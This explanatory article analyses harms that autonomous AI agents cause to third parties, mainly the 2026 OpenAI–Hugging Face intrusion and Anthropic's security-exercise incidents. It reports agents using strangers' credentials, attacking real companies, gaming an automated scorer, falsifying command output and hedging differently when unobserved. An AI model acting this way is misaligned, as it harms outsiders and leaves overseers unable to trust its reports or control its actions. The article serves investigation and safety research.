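# Harms Autonomous AI Agents Cause to Third Parties While Pursuing Other Goals

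## What it means for an agent to harm a third party

An AI agent is a model that completes a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running code, browsing the web or sending messages. Agents sometimes harm people and organisations that have nothing to do with the task. A small case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents had found a working login, exposed on the public internet, for a stranger's account at an online storage service. From 9 to 13 July they kept files in the account, including other people's credentials. No person told them to use it; they did so because they needed storage. OpenAI describes the episode in an August 2026 technical report, which does not name the service.

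A model's developer is the organisation that trained it, and an agent's operator is whoever sets it running. OpenAI was both in July, but when a business uses an OpenAI agent for its own paperwork, the business is the operator. A third party is a person or organisation that neither gave the agent its task nor agreed to be affected by it. This definition excludes some parties that businesses would call third parties. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls the testing firm Irregular a "third-party" partner, but Irregular took part in the tests willingly. The definition also excludes losses to the developer, such as the outage in early July when agents in an earlier round of OpenAI's test overloaded one of the company's internal software stores until it went offline.

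Unauthorised use of an account harms its owner even when nothing is damaged, though much less than the loss or publication of their data would. OpenAI found no sign of damage to the storage service or its data beyond the use of one account. But for five days that account held material from a break-in at another company, Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and datasets. The owner of such an account has to change the login, work out what happened and perhaps explain why the files were stored under their name.

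### Three routes to an outsider

The stranger's account was an intermediate resource, which is a third party's account, machine, data or trust that an agent uses as a step towards its goal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes another from the same episode. One agent took over the space that a customer was renting from the cloud computing company Modal Labs and used it as a relay. The injured party was the customer, since Modal's own platform was not harmed.

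An agent can also attack the wrong target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the model Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a made-up company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The made-up company shared its name with a real web domain, and a set-up error had left the test machine connected to the internet. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one and attacked it instead, extracting credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. It treated the real company as its target rather than as a route to another one. In a fuller assessment that September, Anthropic added that the model had recognised the company as real but wrongly assumed that the exercise covered it.

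Harm can also be a side effect, a change the agent causes that is neither its goal nor a step towards it. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, intended for a fictional company, on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The model had no information that this company existed.

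The harm to the security company began as a side effect, but the package sent back the company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into its systems. At that point the model was using the company as a resource. It had used PyPI as a resource from the beginning, since the plan relied on other people's computers trusting PyPI. The incident could arguably also count as mistaken identity, because the model's written reasoning treated the scanners as scripted parts of the test. Since one incident can fit several categories, it is safer to classify the harm to each victim, or even at each moment, than the incident as a whole.

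Misuse is different because a person orders the harm. OpenAI, for example, expects attackers to deliberately direct groups of agents against chosen organisations. The agents described so far were also told to attack something, but nobody told them to attack these outsiders. The distinction is less clear when an operator suspects that an agent will take other people's property without permission and runs it anyway. The agent's conduct may be the same in both cases, and only the operator's suspicion moves the case towards misuse.

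### Why an ordinary goal leads there

An instrumental subgoal is something an agent seeks only because it helps with the assigned goal, such as a login, storage or computing power. Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, that almost any goal produces such subgoals. The lecture's example is a chess-playing robot that always picks the actions most likely to win it games. The robot will resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. It will also try to acquire resources, because more space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal. Nothing about chess makes such a system "care about who you hurt in getting those resources".

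Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will*. Some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Omohundro had called these aims "drives", but Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file a tax return because not filing would interfere with other things they want, not because they feel a drive to file. An agent can likewise seek a stranger's login only because it would help the agent achieve another goal.

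Bostrom mostly had in mind machines that colonise space, but one of the paper's qualifications also applies well to present-day agents. An agent may not bother to acquire more when doing so takes a lot of effort, but it may continue for even a slight gain when the effort is close to zero. Using an exposed login takes almost no effort. On this reasoning, present-day agents should mostly take what outsiders have left poorly secured, and several cases fit. The application on Modal required no password, and Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and similar basic gaps. The agents that broke into Hugging Face fit less well, since they worked much harder to get in.

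The task need not involve hacking. On 13 May 2026, in an OpenAI training run, an agent needed a protein database file. It searched public sources without success, reasoned that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face, and used a Hugging Face user's exposed login to look for the file there. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its own incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. The OpenAI case is some evidence against assuming the same of agents in general, although it involved another company's model, still in training, and a far smaller step than those in Anthropic's incidents.

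In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) formalized the instrumental convergence claim about power in decision theory and found at least an element of truth in it, but possibly little predictive use. Without knowing an agent's final goal, one cannot always say which of its options would give it more power. This is less of a problem for predicting third-party harm than for forecasts about superintelligence, because an operator usually knows the agent's task and can ask which of other people's things would help with it.

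### The loss that the objective leaves out

An agent may take an outsider's property because it is useful, and *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) explains why nothing holds the agent back. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If somebody cares about one of those variables, the result may be very bad: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." The system need not be hostile to cause this harm, since it can do so just by taking resources from something its objective leaves out.

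Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* works through a two-variable example about happiness and beauty that can also illustrate harm to a third party. Here x is an agent's progress on its task, and y is what an outsider gets to keep. Both start at 3, and neither can fall below 0. Resources are limited, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. The agent's objective includes only x.

At the start the sum is 8 + 8 = 16, which leaves enough slack for the agent to raise x to about 3.58 without harming the outsider. Beyond that point, it can raise x only by lowering y. The agent continues until y is 0 and x is about 4.25, so the outsider loses all 3 for the agent's last 0.66 of progress. Someone who valued both equally would have settled at about 3.32 each. The agent's objective does not include y, so by its own measure nothing went wrong at any stage.

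Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built the model that Neth uses and proved a general version of the result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. If increasing any feature uses up shared resources, then optimising an incomplete objective to the limit drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. Neth points out that the theorem concerns where the process ends, not how fast it gets there, and that the total need not fall. If the example starts at 2 and 2, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, but the third party's 2 still falls to 0 and somebody else gets the gain. The condition about shared resources matters more in practice, because many tasks don't compete for anything an outsider has, and in those tasks omitting the outsider's interests from the objective does no damage.

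### Models that are not maximisers

Critics of the argument point out that trained language models do not optimize a formula with a single variable. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that Bostrom conflates: that something would help an agent reach its goal, and that the agent will therefore pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter. On this view, language models have picked up comparable concerns. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons.

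Thorstad is arguing against the prediction that AI will permanently disempower humanity. The objection is strong against that prediction, because an agent would have to set almost everything else aside to do that. It would have to set aside much less to borrow a login, and Thorstad admits to occasionally bending a scruple, though not dramatically. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence of what it will do many hours into a task it has been unable to complete. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI's agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway.

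The argument can therefore replace the pure maximiser with two weaker premises: the agent keeps trying after the intended way has failed, and it gives outsiders too little weight, though not necessarily none. Suppose the agent in Neth's example now maximises x + wy, where w is the weight it gives to the outsider. Its best point satisfies 2ʸ = w · 2ˣ, unless that would make y negative, in which case y is 0.

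| Weight on the outsider (w) | Progress on the task (x) | What the outsider keeps (y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 4.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 |
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 |

Any weight below 1/19, a little over 0.05, protects the outsider no better than a weight of zero. At 0.1, the outsider keeps less than a third of the original 3. This calculation assumes that the agent maximises something, and nobody can measure such a weight in a real model. The example illustrates the more general point that an agent can have a genuine concern about harming outsiders and still harm them if its motivation to complete the task is stronger.

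There is decent evidence for both premises. On persistence, OpenAI reports that its models rarely gave up on tasks in the July test, even those that may have been impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they traded ways of getting round the test. On weight, Anthropic found "recklessness" in its own models, by which it means a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Lawyers use the word for consciously taking an unjustified risk, which is a claim about a state of mind. Anthropic's assessment found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned one, so these harms did not require a hidden goal.

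### A cost outside the decision

Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside the decision an externality. For example, a factory saves on disposal by emptying its waste into a river, and the fishery downstream bears the loss. When an agent harms a third party, the loss can be missing both from the agent's objective and from the accounts of the developer and operator, who collect whatever the task yields. Companies that do not bear the loss have less reason to spend money on avoiding it, for example on training that penalises side effects, and will tend to run their agents too freely even if everyone who works there means well.

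People often deal with harms like these by contract. A customer whose agent does bad work can invoke the terms of service or stop paying. The owner of the storage account had no agreement with OpenAI covering the test, and probably could not have had one, because the agents found the account during the run. In the PyPI case, neither Anthropic nor the model had identified in advance who would install the package. Hugging Face is a partial exception because OpenAI was already a customer, but selling OpenAI an account did not mean that Hugging Face agreed to be part of its experiments.

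Some victims cannot complain because they do not know they have been harmed. When Anthropic published its first account on 30 July, it had reached two of the three companies that its models had broken into. Neither had noticed the intrusion, and Anthropic was still trying to contact the third.

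## Reconstructing an incident: who was used, and for what

Three accounts describe the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face in detail, one from the company, one from OpenAI, and one from researchers at METR and at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. This makes the incident a good model for attribution, which means establishing which agent carried out an action and which operator was behind it.

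Investigators preserve the logs, list every credential the agents touched and trace each one to its owner. They then compare the victim's records with those of a suspected operator, and notify the people affected. These steps are familiar from ordinary break-ins, but they take more work with agents because hundreds can act at once and each may use resources belonging to a different third party.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

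OpenAI's July test used ExploitGym, a benchmark for hacking skill. In each task, the agent must use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products.

METR reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

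The agents were not assigned to break into Hugging Face. Agents in several test runs guessed that the platform might host material about their tasks, and obtaining it became an instrumental subgoal. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to copy. Hugging Face, working from the outside, inferred the same in its technical timeline of 27 July, writing that the agents were trying to "steal the test solutions" instead of solving the tasks (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

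METR's researchers, who had access to the agents' written reasoning, think the agents went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how an automated scorer worked. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible to solve legitimately. They had also worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, but they did not submit those flags because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.

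OpenAI had not set up any such check. According to METR, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they had already calculated, so the intrusion was unnecessary even for the agents' own goal.

The difference in motive affects where an investigator should look for damage. Solutions would probably have been in a few benchmark datasets, but clues about a scorer could have been almost anywhere. One agent that assigned work to others wrote that the programs used in the test were probably separate from Hugging Face's computers, but it asked other agents to search the internal network in case they were not. Such a wide search helps to explain why the agents collected so much material unrelated to benchmark answers.

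### The dates

| Date (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 July | Agents take over a customer's container on Modal and begin storing files in a stranger's account at another service |
| 10 July | An agent finds exposed logins of Hugging Face users and shares them with other agents |
| 11 July | Agents extract credentials from Hugging Face's live systems and, by the afternoon, run their own commands there |
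| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to groups of servers and download private benchmark files |
| 13 July | Agents download private source code; Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI reveals agents attacking the company's own systems |
| 20 July | The two companies link their investigations |
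| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

The first internal information left a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, and the last action that Hugging Face recovered took place at 14:14 on 13 July. These times are just under 58 hours apart, which fits the company's description of roughly two and a half days inside its systems. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) instead reported that an agent was in the system for two and a half days before the hacking began. It also referred to two agents, but there were two models and several hundred agents.

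At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why. Traffic between the agents fell sharply afterwards, but some of the worst losses came later, so the level of activity was a poor guide to whether the worst was over. OpenAI dates the theft of database credentials and dozens of keys to other companies' services to the afternoon of 12 July, and the download of the source code to the first hour of 13 July.

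### Preserving the records

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, and attributes the detection to a combination of several signals. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, possibly because the intrusion had spread over a weekend.

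Hugging Face's logs covered only its own systems. For the rest, it depended on logs from the Modal customer's container, which the agents had used as a base. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from there while it was working to stop the intrusion. It then matched them with its own and reconstructed about 17,600 actions, the earliest at 02:28 on 9 July. Much of the evidence about the attack on Hugging Face was therefore in another victim's container, and would have been lost if the customer had deleted it.

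The start of this record is slightly uncertain. OpenAI says an agent first ran a command in the container at 08:30 on 9 July, which is six hours after the first action on Hugging Face's list. The companies may be counting different things, since Hugging Face's list also includes material that agents submitted to the customer's application.

Hugging Face used AI models to analyze the 17,600 actions because reading them by hand would have taken too long. The first models it tried refused much of the work, because the logs were full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The analysis then took hours, and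 Hugging Face says it would usually take days. Running the model on its own computers also kept Hugging Face from sending the stolen credentials in the logs to another company. It advises others to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

### Following each credential to its owner

A list of credentials shows which accounts an agent could have used, but an investigator still has to find out who owned them and whether the agent used them. The table covers the third parties that the published reports describe. OpenAI uses "Organization 1" to refer to the storage service where its agents kept files in a stranger's account.

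| Third party | What the agents got from it | What it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The ability to run commands on 41 production workers (live processes that handle users' datasets); four private code repositories; keys to its private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging | The secrecy of its code and keys; the time it spent rebuilding servers and replacing credentials |
| Hugging Face users with exposed logins | Accounts that could publish on the platform | Control over what appeared under their names |
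| Owners of private datasets on Hugging Face | Benchmark files, including one of 731 MB | The secrecy of the files |
| The account holder at Organization 1 | Storage, and a place to stage files for later attacks | Sole control of the account |
| A customer renting a container from Modal | An internet-connected computer to use as a relay | Control of the container |
| Companies whose service keys Hugging Face held | Dozens of keys | Unknown |
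| Public web services, such as tools for testing web requests, taking screenshots and sharing text | Ways to pass on requests and results | A little computing capacity |
| Modal and Organization 1 | The platforms on which the container and the account ran | No known damage to their own systems |

The agents ran their own commands on machines belonging to two of these parties, Hugging Face and the Modal customer. They logged in to the accounts of the Hugging Face users and the account holder at Organization 1 with login details that were already public, which gave them the owners' access. They used the public web services much as any visitor could, but for a purpose the owners probably would not have welcomed.

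At least some of the files that the agents left at Organization 1 were publicly accessible, and OpenAI later had to arrange their removal. One agent also slightly changed the owner's own material by adding a label to an existing repository in the account. On Hugging Face, an agent copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. The owner of those rows lost more than the owner of the account that published them, although nobody had directly broken into anything belonging to the rows' owner.

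The case of the Modal customer shows why an investigator shouldn't stop at the first address in the logs. The agents sent commands to Hugging Face from this customer's container, and on 12 July they connected it to Hugging Face's private network. To someone with only Hugging Face's records, the customer could easily have looked like the attacker. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who linked the container to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym, and OpenAI later confirmed that the container ran a CyberGym application. The 731 MB file was also CyberGym material. If the container and the file belonged to the same people, the researchers whose work the test was based on lost control of a computer and the secrecy of their files, even though, as Hugging Face notes, ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running OpenAI's evaluation.

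Modal was also at some risk of being blamed. Hugging Face's timeline at first described the container only as hosted on another provider's infrastructure. After news reports named Modal, Hugging Face revised it to clarify that a customer had left an application open and that Modal's infrastructure was intact.

### What is missing from the table

The table probably leaves some people out. On 28 July OpenAI said that its models had got into four accounts on four services, apparently not counting Hugging Face, but it did not name them. Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report in which a source identified Modal as one of the four. OpenAI's August report describes the Modal customer and the account at Organization 1, which leaves two accounts unexplained. There may be more to disclose, because METR's researchers withheld some of the search terms that OpenAI had used to find relevant records. Those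 terms mention outside services that nobody has yet publicly connected with the incident.

The number of borrowed Hugging Face logins is also uncertain. OpenAI says an agent found 14 in a public dataset on 10 July. METR mentions two working logins, almost certainly from the same discovery. OpenAI's figure is safer to use for notifying people, since an unnecessary warning does the recipient little harm.

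On 26 May, agents in an OpenAI training run found six exposed logins of Hugging Face users and used them to create material on the platform, including a small application that relayed web traffic. OpenAI treats this as separate from the July intrusion because it has found no connection between the two. These users have the same reason as those in July to want to know what was done with their logins.

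Hugging Face says five customer datasets were accessed, but its description of them has changed. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian copied an earlier wording in which the only customer content accessed was a set of challenge solutions from ExploitGym and CyberGym. Schneier quotes a later wording in which the datasets' names and files only "suggest a connection" to those challenges. The later wording is less reassuring because it leaves open what the files contained.

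The figure also covers only customers' content. It excludes Hugging Face's own code and credentials, as well as some records about searches on the platform, which the agents also read. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach warns against reading too much into limited findings like this. Finding that no tampered software reached the public doesn't show that the agents couldn't change any. They did change one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and submitted a draft change for review. Hugging Face's first disclosure was still right that its published software was clean, because nobody merged or released the draft.

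### Matching the victim with the operator

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that a system of AI agents had carried it out but not who was running them. It had no agent identifier, a checkable label that links an agent's actions to a responsible person or organisation. The company suggested that the operator might have used either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. Both suggestions were wrong, as the operator was a leading developer testing its own models with some safeguards deliberately removed.

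OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its data was safe. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym run and started to shut the test down, but they still saw no connection with Hugging Face.

The investigation led to the account at Organization 1 where the agents had been keeping files. On 20 July, the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among those files. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own break-in, and that its investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server and the same account at Organization 1.

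Together, these three matches make coincidence very unlikely, though each would have been weaker evidence alone. The shared credential would prove little if it had been exposed on the public internet, where different intruders could have found it independently. The server address pointed to OpenAI, but OpenAI was a customer, so plenty of innocent traffic must have pointed there too. METR found that on 10 July, Hugging Face had turned some of the agents away as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. The account at Organization 1 was the strongest link between the two investigations, because it belonged to an unrelated third party and neither company had an ordinary reason to find it in its records.

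The discovery also depended on luck. The alert on 19 July came six days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion, and it concerned attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. It is unclear when OpenAI would have learned what the agents had done elsewhere if they had not also attacked its systems that weekend. The contact on 17 July might have led to the discovery three days earlier if OpenAI had also asked whether any of its own addresses appeared in Hugging Face's logs. That assumes Hugging Face had found the address by then, and neither company has published the date when it was found.

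### Who noticed what, and when

The accounts of the first contact differ by a day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists it under 16 July, in a chronology compiled from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. OpenAI's written report places it on the day after Hugging Face's disclosure. The written date is probably more accurate, since OpenAI had three more weeks to check it. The difference matters little, because both accounts put the contact before OpenAI suspected its own agents.

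The companies' accounts conflicted more on how the agents had got in. The Record noted that OpenAI's first statement mentioned stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face had described a malicious dataset. The later reports show that these were all parts of one break-in, which each company had first seen from its own side.

It is harder to establish what OpenAI knew beforehand. Fortune (2026) reported that the company discovered its agents' improvised message board in early July and shut it down, and that the agents then built another. In its August report, OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the board or its significance at that point. The same report shows that other staff already knew about it. One internal team saw agents using a board on 26 May, around the time it also saw them reaching the internet without permission.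 On 27 June, staff responding to an alert linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop.

These statements are compatible if what the people on call knew never reached the people in charge. That would still count against OpenAI as an organisation, and it affects how surprising the July intrusion should have been. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI designed the monitoring after learning what to look for.

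### What METR and Redwood Research could check

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. METR took no payment, but it accepted around $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases it points out.

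METR's findings largely agree with OpenAI's. Both reports name the same two models and say the research model played the leading role. They agree that agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, shared what they found on the message board, took over the Modal customer's container on 9 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Both also conclude that when agents tried to hide their actions, they were trying to fool an automated scorer. METR saw no attempts to fool humans, and OpenAI found little evidence of any.

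This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be, because METR worked from records that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI used METR's findings in its own report. METR also relied on timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the break-in. Hugging Face's server logs are better independent evidence, and they support the main dates. METR's strongest contribution is on the agents' motives, where its researchers saw evidence that Hugging Face lacked and reached a different conclusion from OpenAI's.

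METR and OpenAI also seem to disagree about whether the agents' records are reliable. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had falsified the output of a command. All the cases it found were small experiments. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, but METR believed it had the real ones. Either way, an investigator should check an agent's record against the victim's wherever possible, since falsifying a transcript does not change the logs on someone else's server.

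Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack. One of these AI assistants missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another described the draft change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had given the change a false, harmless-sounding description. METR saw no sign that the assistants lied, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed.

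METR had agreed with OpenAI not to cover several subjects, including the extent of the security damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Its researchers did not look into whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. The list of third parties therefore comes almost entirely from what OpenAI and Hugging Face have chosen to publish.

### Notifying the people affected

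It makes sense to start notifying people before attribution is complete, because a stolen credential is dangerous as long as it works. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials before it knew that its own agents had carried out the break-in. The reply to that warning also established who was behind it.

In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face advised all users, as a precaution, to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. It also promised to contact affected parties directly where required. A public warning like this can reach people the investigators have not yet identified, but it is less useful to someone who no longer uses their account and never sees the announcement.

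According to Forlini, OpenAI said on 28 July only that it would notify the owners of the four services. The owner of a service is often not the account holder. In Modal's case, the intrusion affected a customer rather than Modal itself, and that customer needed to hear about it. An operator may have only a login and not know whose it is, so it usually has to go through the service, but it can ask the service to pass the message on and confirm that someone received it.

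The message should say more than that a login has leaked. The account holder at Organization 1 could have replaced the password without learning that another company's credentials had stayed in the account until OpenAI's clean-up, or that an agent had altered one of the repositories. Useful details include when the account was used, what the agents stored or changed, and whether anyone else could have seen it. The operator should also save copies before removing anything, as OpenAI did with the files at Organization 1, because the account holder may need them to explain what happened.

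The owners of the public web services are the least likely to have heard about the incident. OpenAI's report does not name the services, and the agents' requests may have looked like ordinary use. Telling the owners would do little to repair the harm, which was small in each case, but it would let them search their logs, where they might find traces of other agents that no operator has noticed yet.

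## Judging why the agent went ahead

Once investigators know whose accounts and machines an agent used, they can ask why it used them. The agent may not have realised that outsiders were involved, it may have realised but thought it had permission, or it may have known it was doing harm and carried on. The harmful action alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate models' motives, says that researchers who have looked closely at alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

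On 9 September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real systems during security exercises. In July the company had described three of them as closer to an operational failure, meaning that people had set up the tests badly. By September it also saw misalignment in them, meaning that the models had not acted as it intended.

### The four incidents

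The incidents involved seven runs of 10 to 34 hours each, all in exercises that Irregular had built around fictional targets. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, which was false, and did not tell them which systems were off limits.

| Model | Whose systems it entered | What it wrote about its surroundings | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Machines that installed its malicious package, and one security company's database | Simulated, with brief doubts | No; the session timed out |
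| Internal research model | One company's system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | Yes, once it recognised the company |
| Opus 4.7 | A company with almost the same name as the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise | No; the company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | A machine belonging to an outside party | Part of the exercise | No; it used up its budget after failing to quit |

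Opus 4.7 probably did the most direct damage. It spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target before turning to the real company. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it then downloaded all the users' email addresses, collected private chats and deleted a user's account.

Mythos 5 had to work much harder to reach anyone. To publish its package on PyPI, it needed an email address, which it thought required a phone number. To buy a number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. It then gave up and found an email provider that did not require one. Anthropic believes that all 15 machines that installed the package belonged to security companies that scan new software. When the session ended, the model was preparing another malicious package.

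The research model lost its target halfway through when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the public internet and spent about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) reasoning about whether what it saw was real. It decided that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet and that the neighbouring machines belonged to other contestants. It broke into one of them, downloaded files and installed a program for controlling the machine remotely. Much later it noticed a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and left it alone.

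The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed the transcript. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command did not work, and it tried seven more times during the run. Between those attempts, it got into an outsider's machine, gathered credentials and read one person's private information. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others and is less worried about it, mainly because the model tried to quit.

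### What the models wrote and what they could recognise

The simplest way to investigate a model's motives is to read the reasoning it writes between actions. This shows the reasons the model gave at the time, but models do not write down everything that affects their actions.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that if the internet were real, publishing the package would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", as Anthropic reported in July. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It treated that date as proof that somebody had staged the scene, but the year was correct.

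To find out whether the evidence that the systems were real was hard to recognize, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results from the run one at a time, without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated a result as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, or about 1%. It had described 72% as part of a simulation and had not said whether the rest were real or simulated.

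Anthropic did the same for the part of the run when the research model was debating the question. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence to be real, while the model had accepted 31% at the time.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that help justify what the model is doing. The company distinguishes it from recklessness, which it defines as continuing a task despite the harm. A model can show either without the other. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, so the worse fault in that case was recklessness.

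Some of the gap between the copies and the original may be reasonable. Anthropic had told the model earlier that there was no internet access, and the copies did not see that context. A person who trusted that statement would also need more evidence before concluding that a website was real. Mythos 5's failure to test whether it was real is harder to excuse. The research model at least ran checks, though it misread them. Mythos 5 ran no systematic checks, and in five places it responded to a sign that its environment was real by noting that its next step would work either way. It made none of those remarks while considering a harmful action, so they are only weak evidence that it did not care.

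### Asking the models directly

Anthropic's researchers also questioned the models by cutting a transcript off at a chosen point, inserting a message from a human and collecting the model's answers. The main weakness of this method is that the answers depend on how the question is worded. A model asked what is going on may answer differently from one asked whether it is connected to the real internet.

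Just after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. This share had fallen to about 15% some 180 actions later and was close to zero when the model published the package, even though the evidence that its actions could affect real systems had grown in the meantime.

The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not see. When it admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was carrying on. It withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it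 to 1 or 2%.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that the model had permission to access the company's system. It usually guessed that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. The concession shows that Opus 4.7 could work out that it had no permission, but the follow-up question largely suggested the answer, so this is poor evidence that the model had already worked it out during the attack.

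In 79% of its answers, the early Opus 4.6 said the machines had most likely been built for the exercise, and in the other 21% it said they were most likely real systems taking part in it. It never said that it was most likely attacking unrelated outsiders, and it always said that it was authorised.

### Changing the evidence

The most informative experiments test a model's behavior rather than rely on its account of itself. Anthropic went back to a point in a transcript, edited what the model had just seen and let it continue. It did this many times and compared how often the model still took the harmful step. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the outside systems' responses, so nobody was at risk.

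This method also has limits. The edits and invented responses may look artificial, and the model starts with a history of harmful steps, which may encourage more of them. Anthropic also used language models to classify most of the results. For these reasons, it is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

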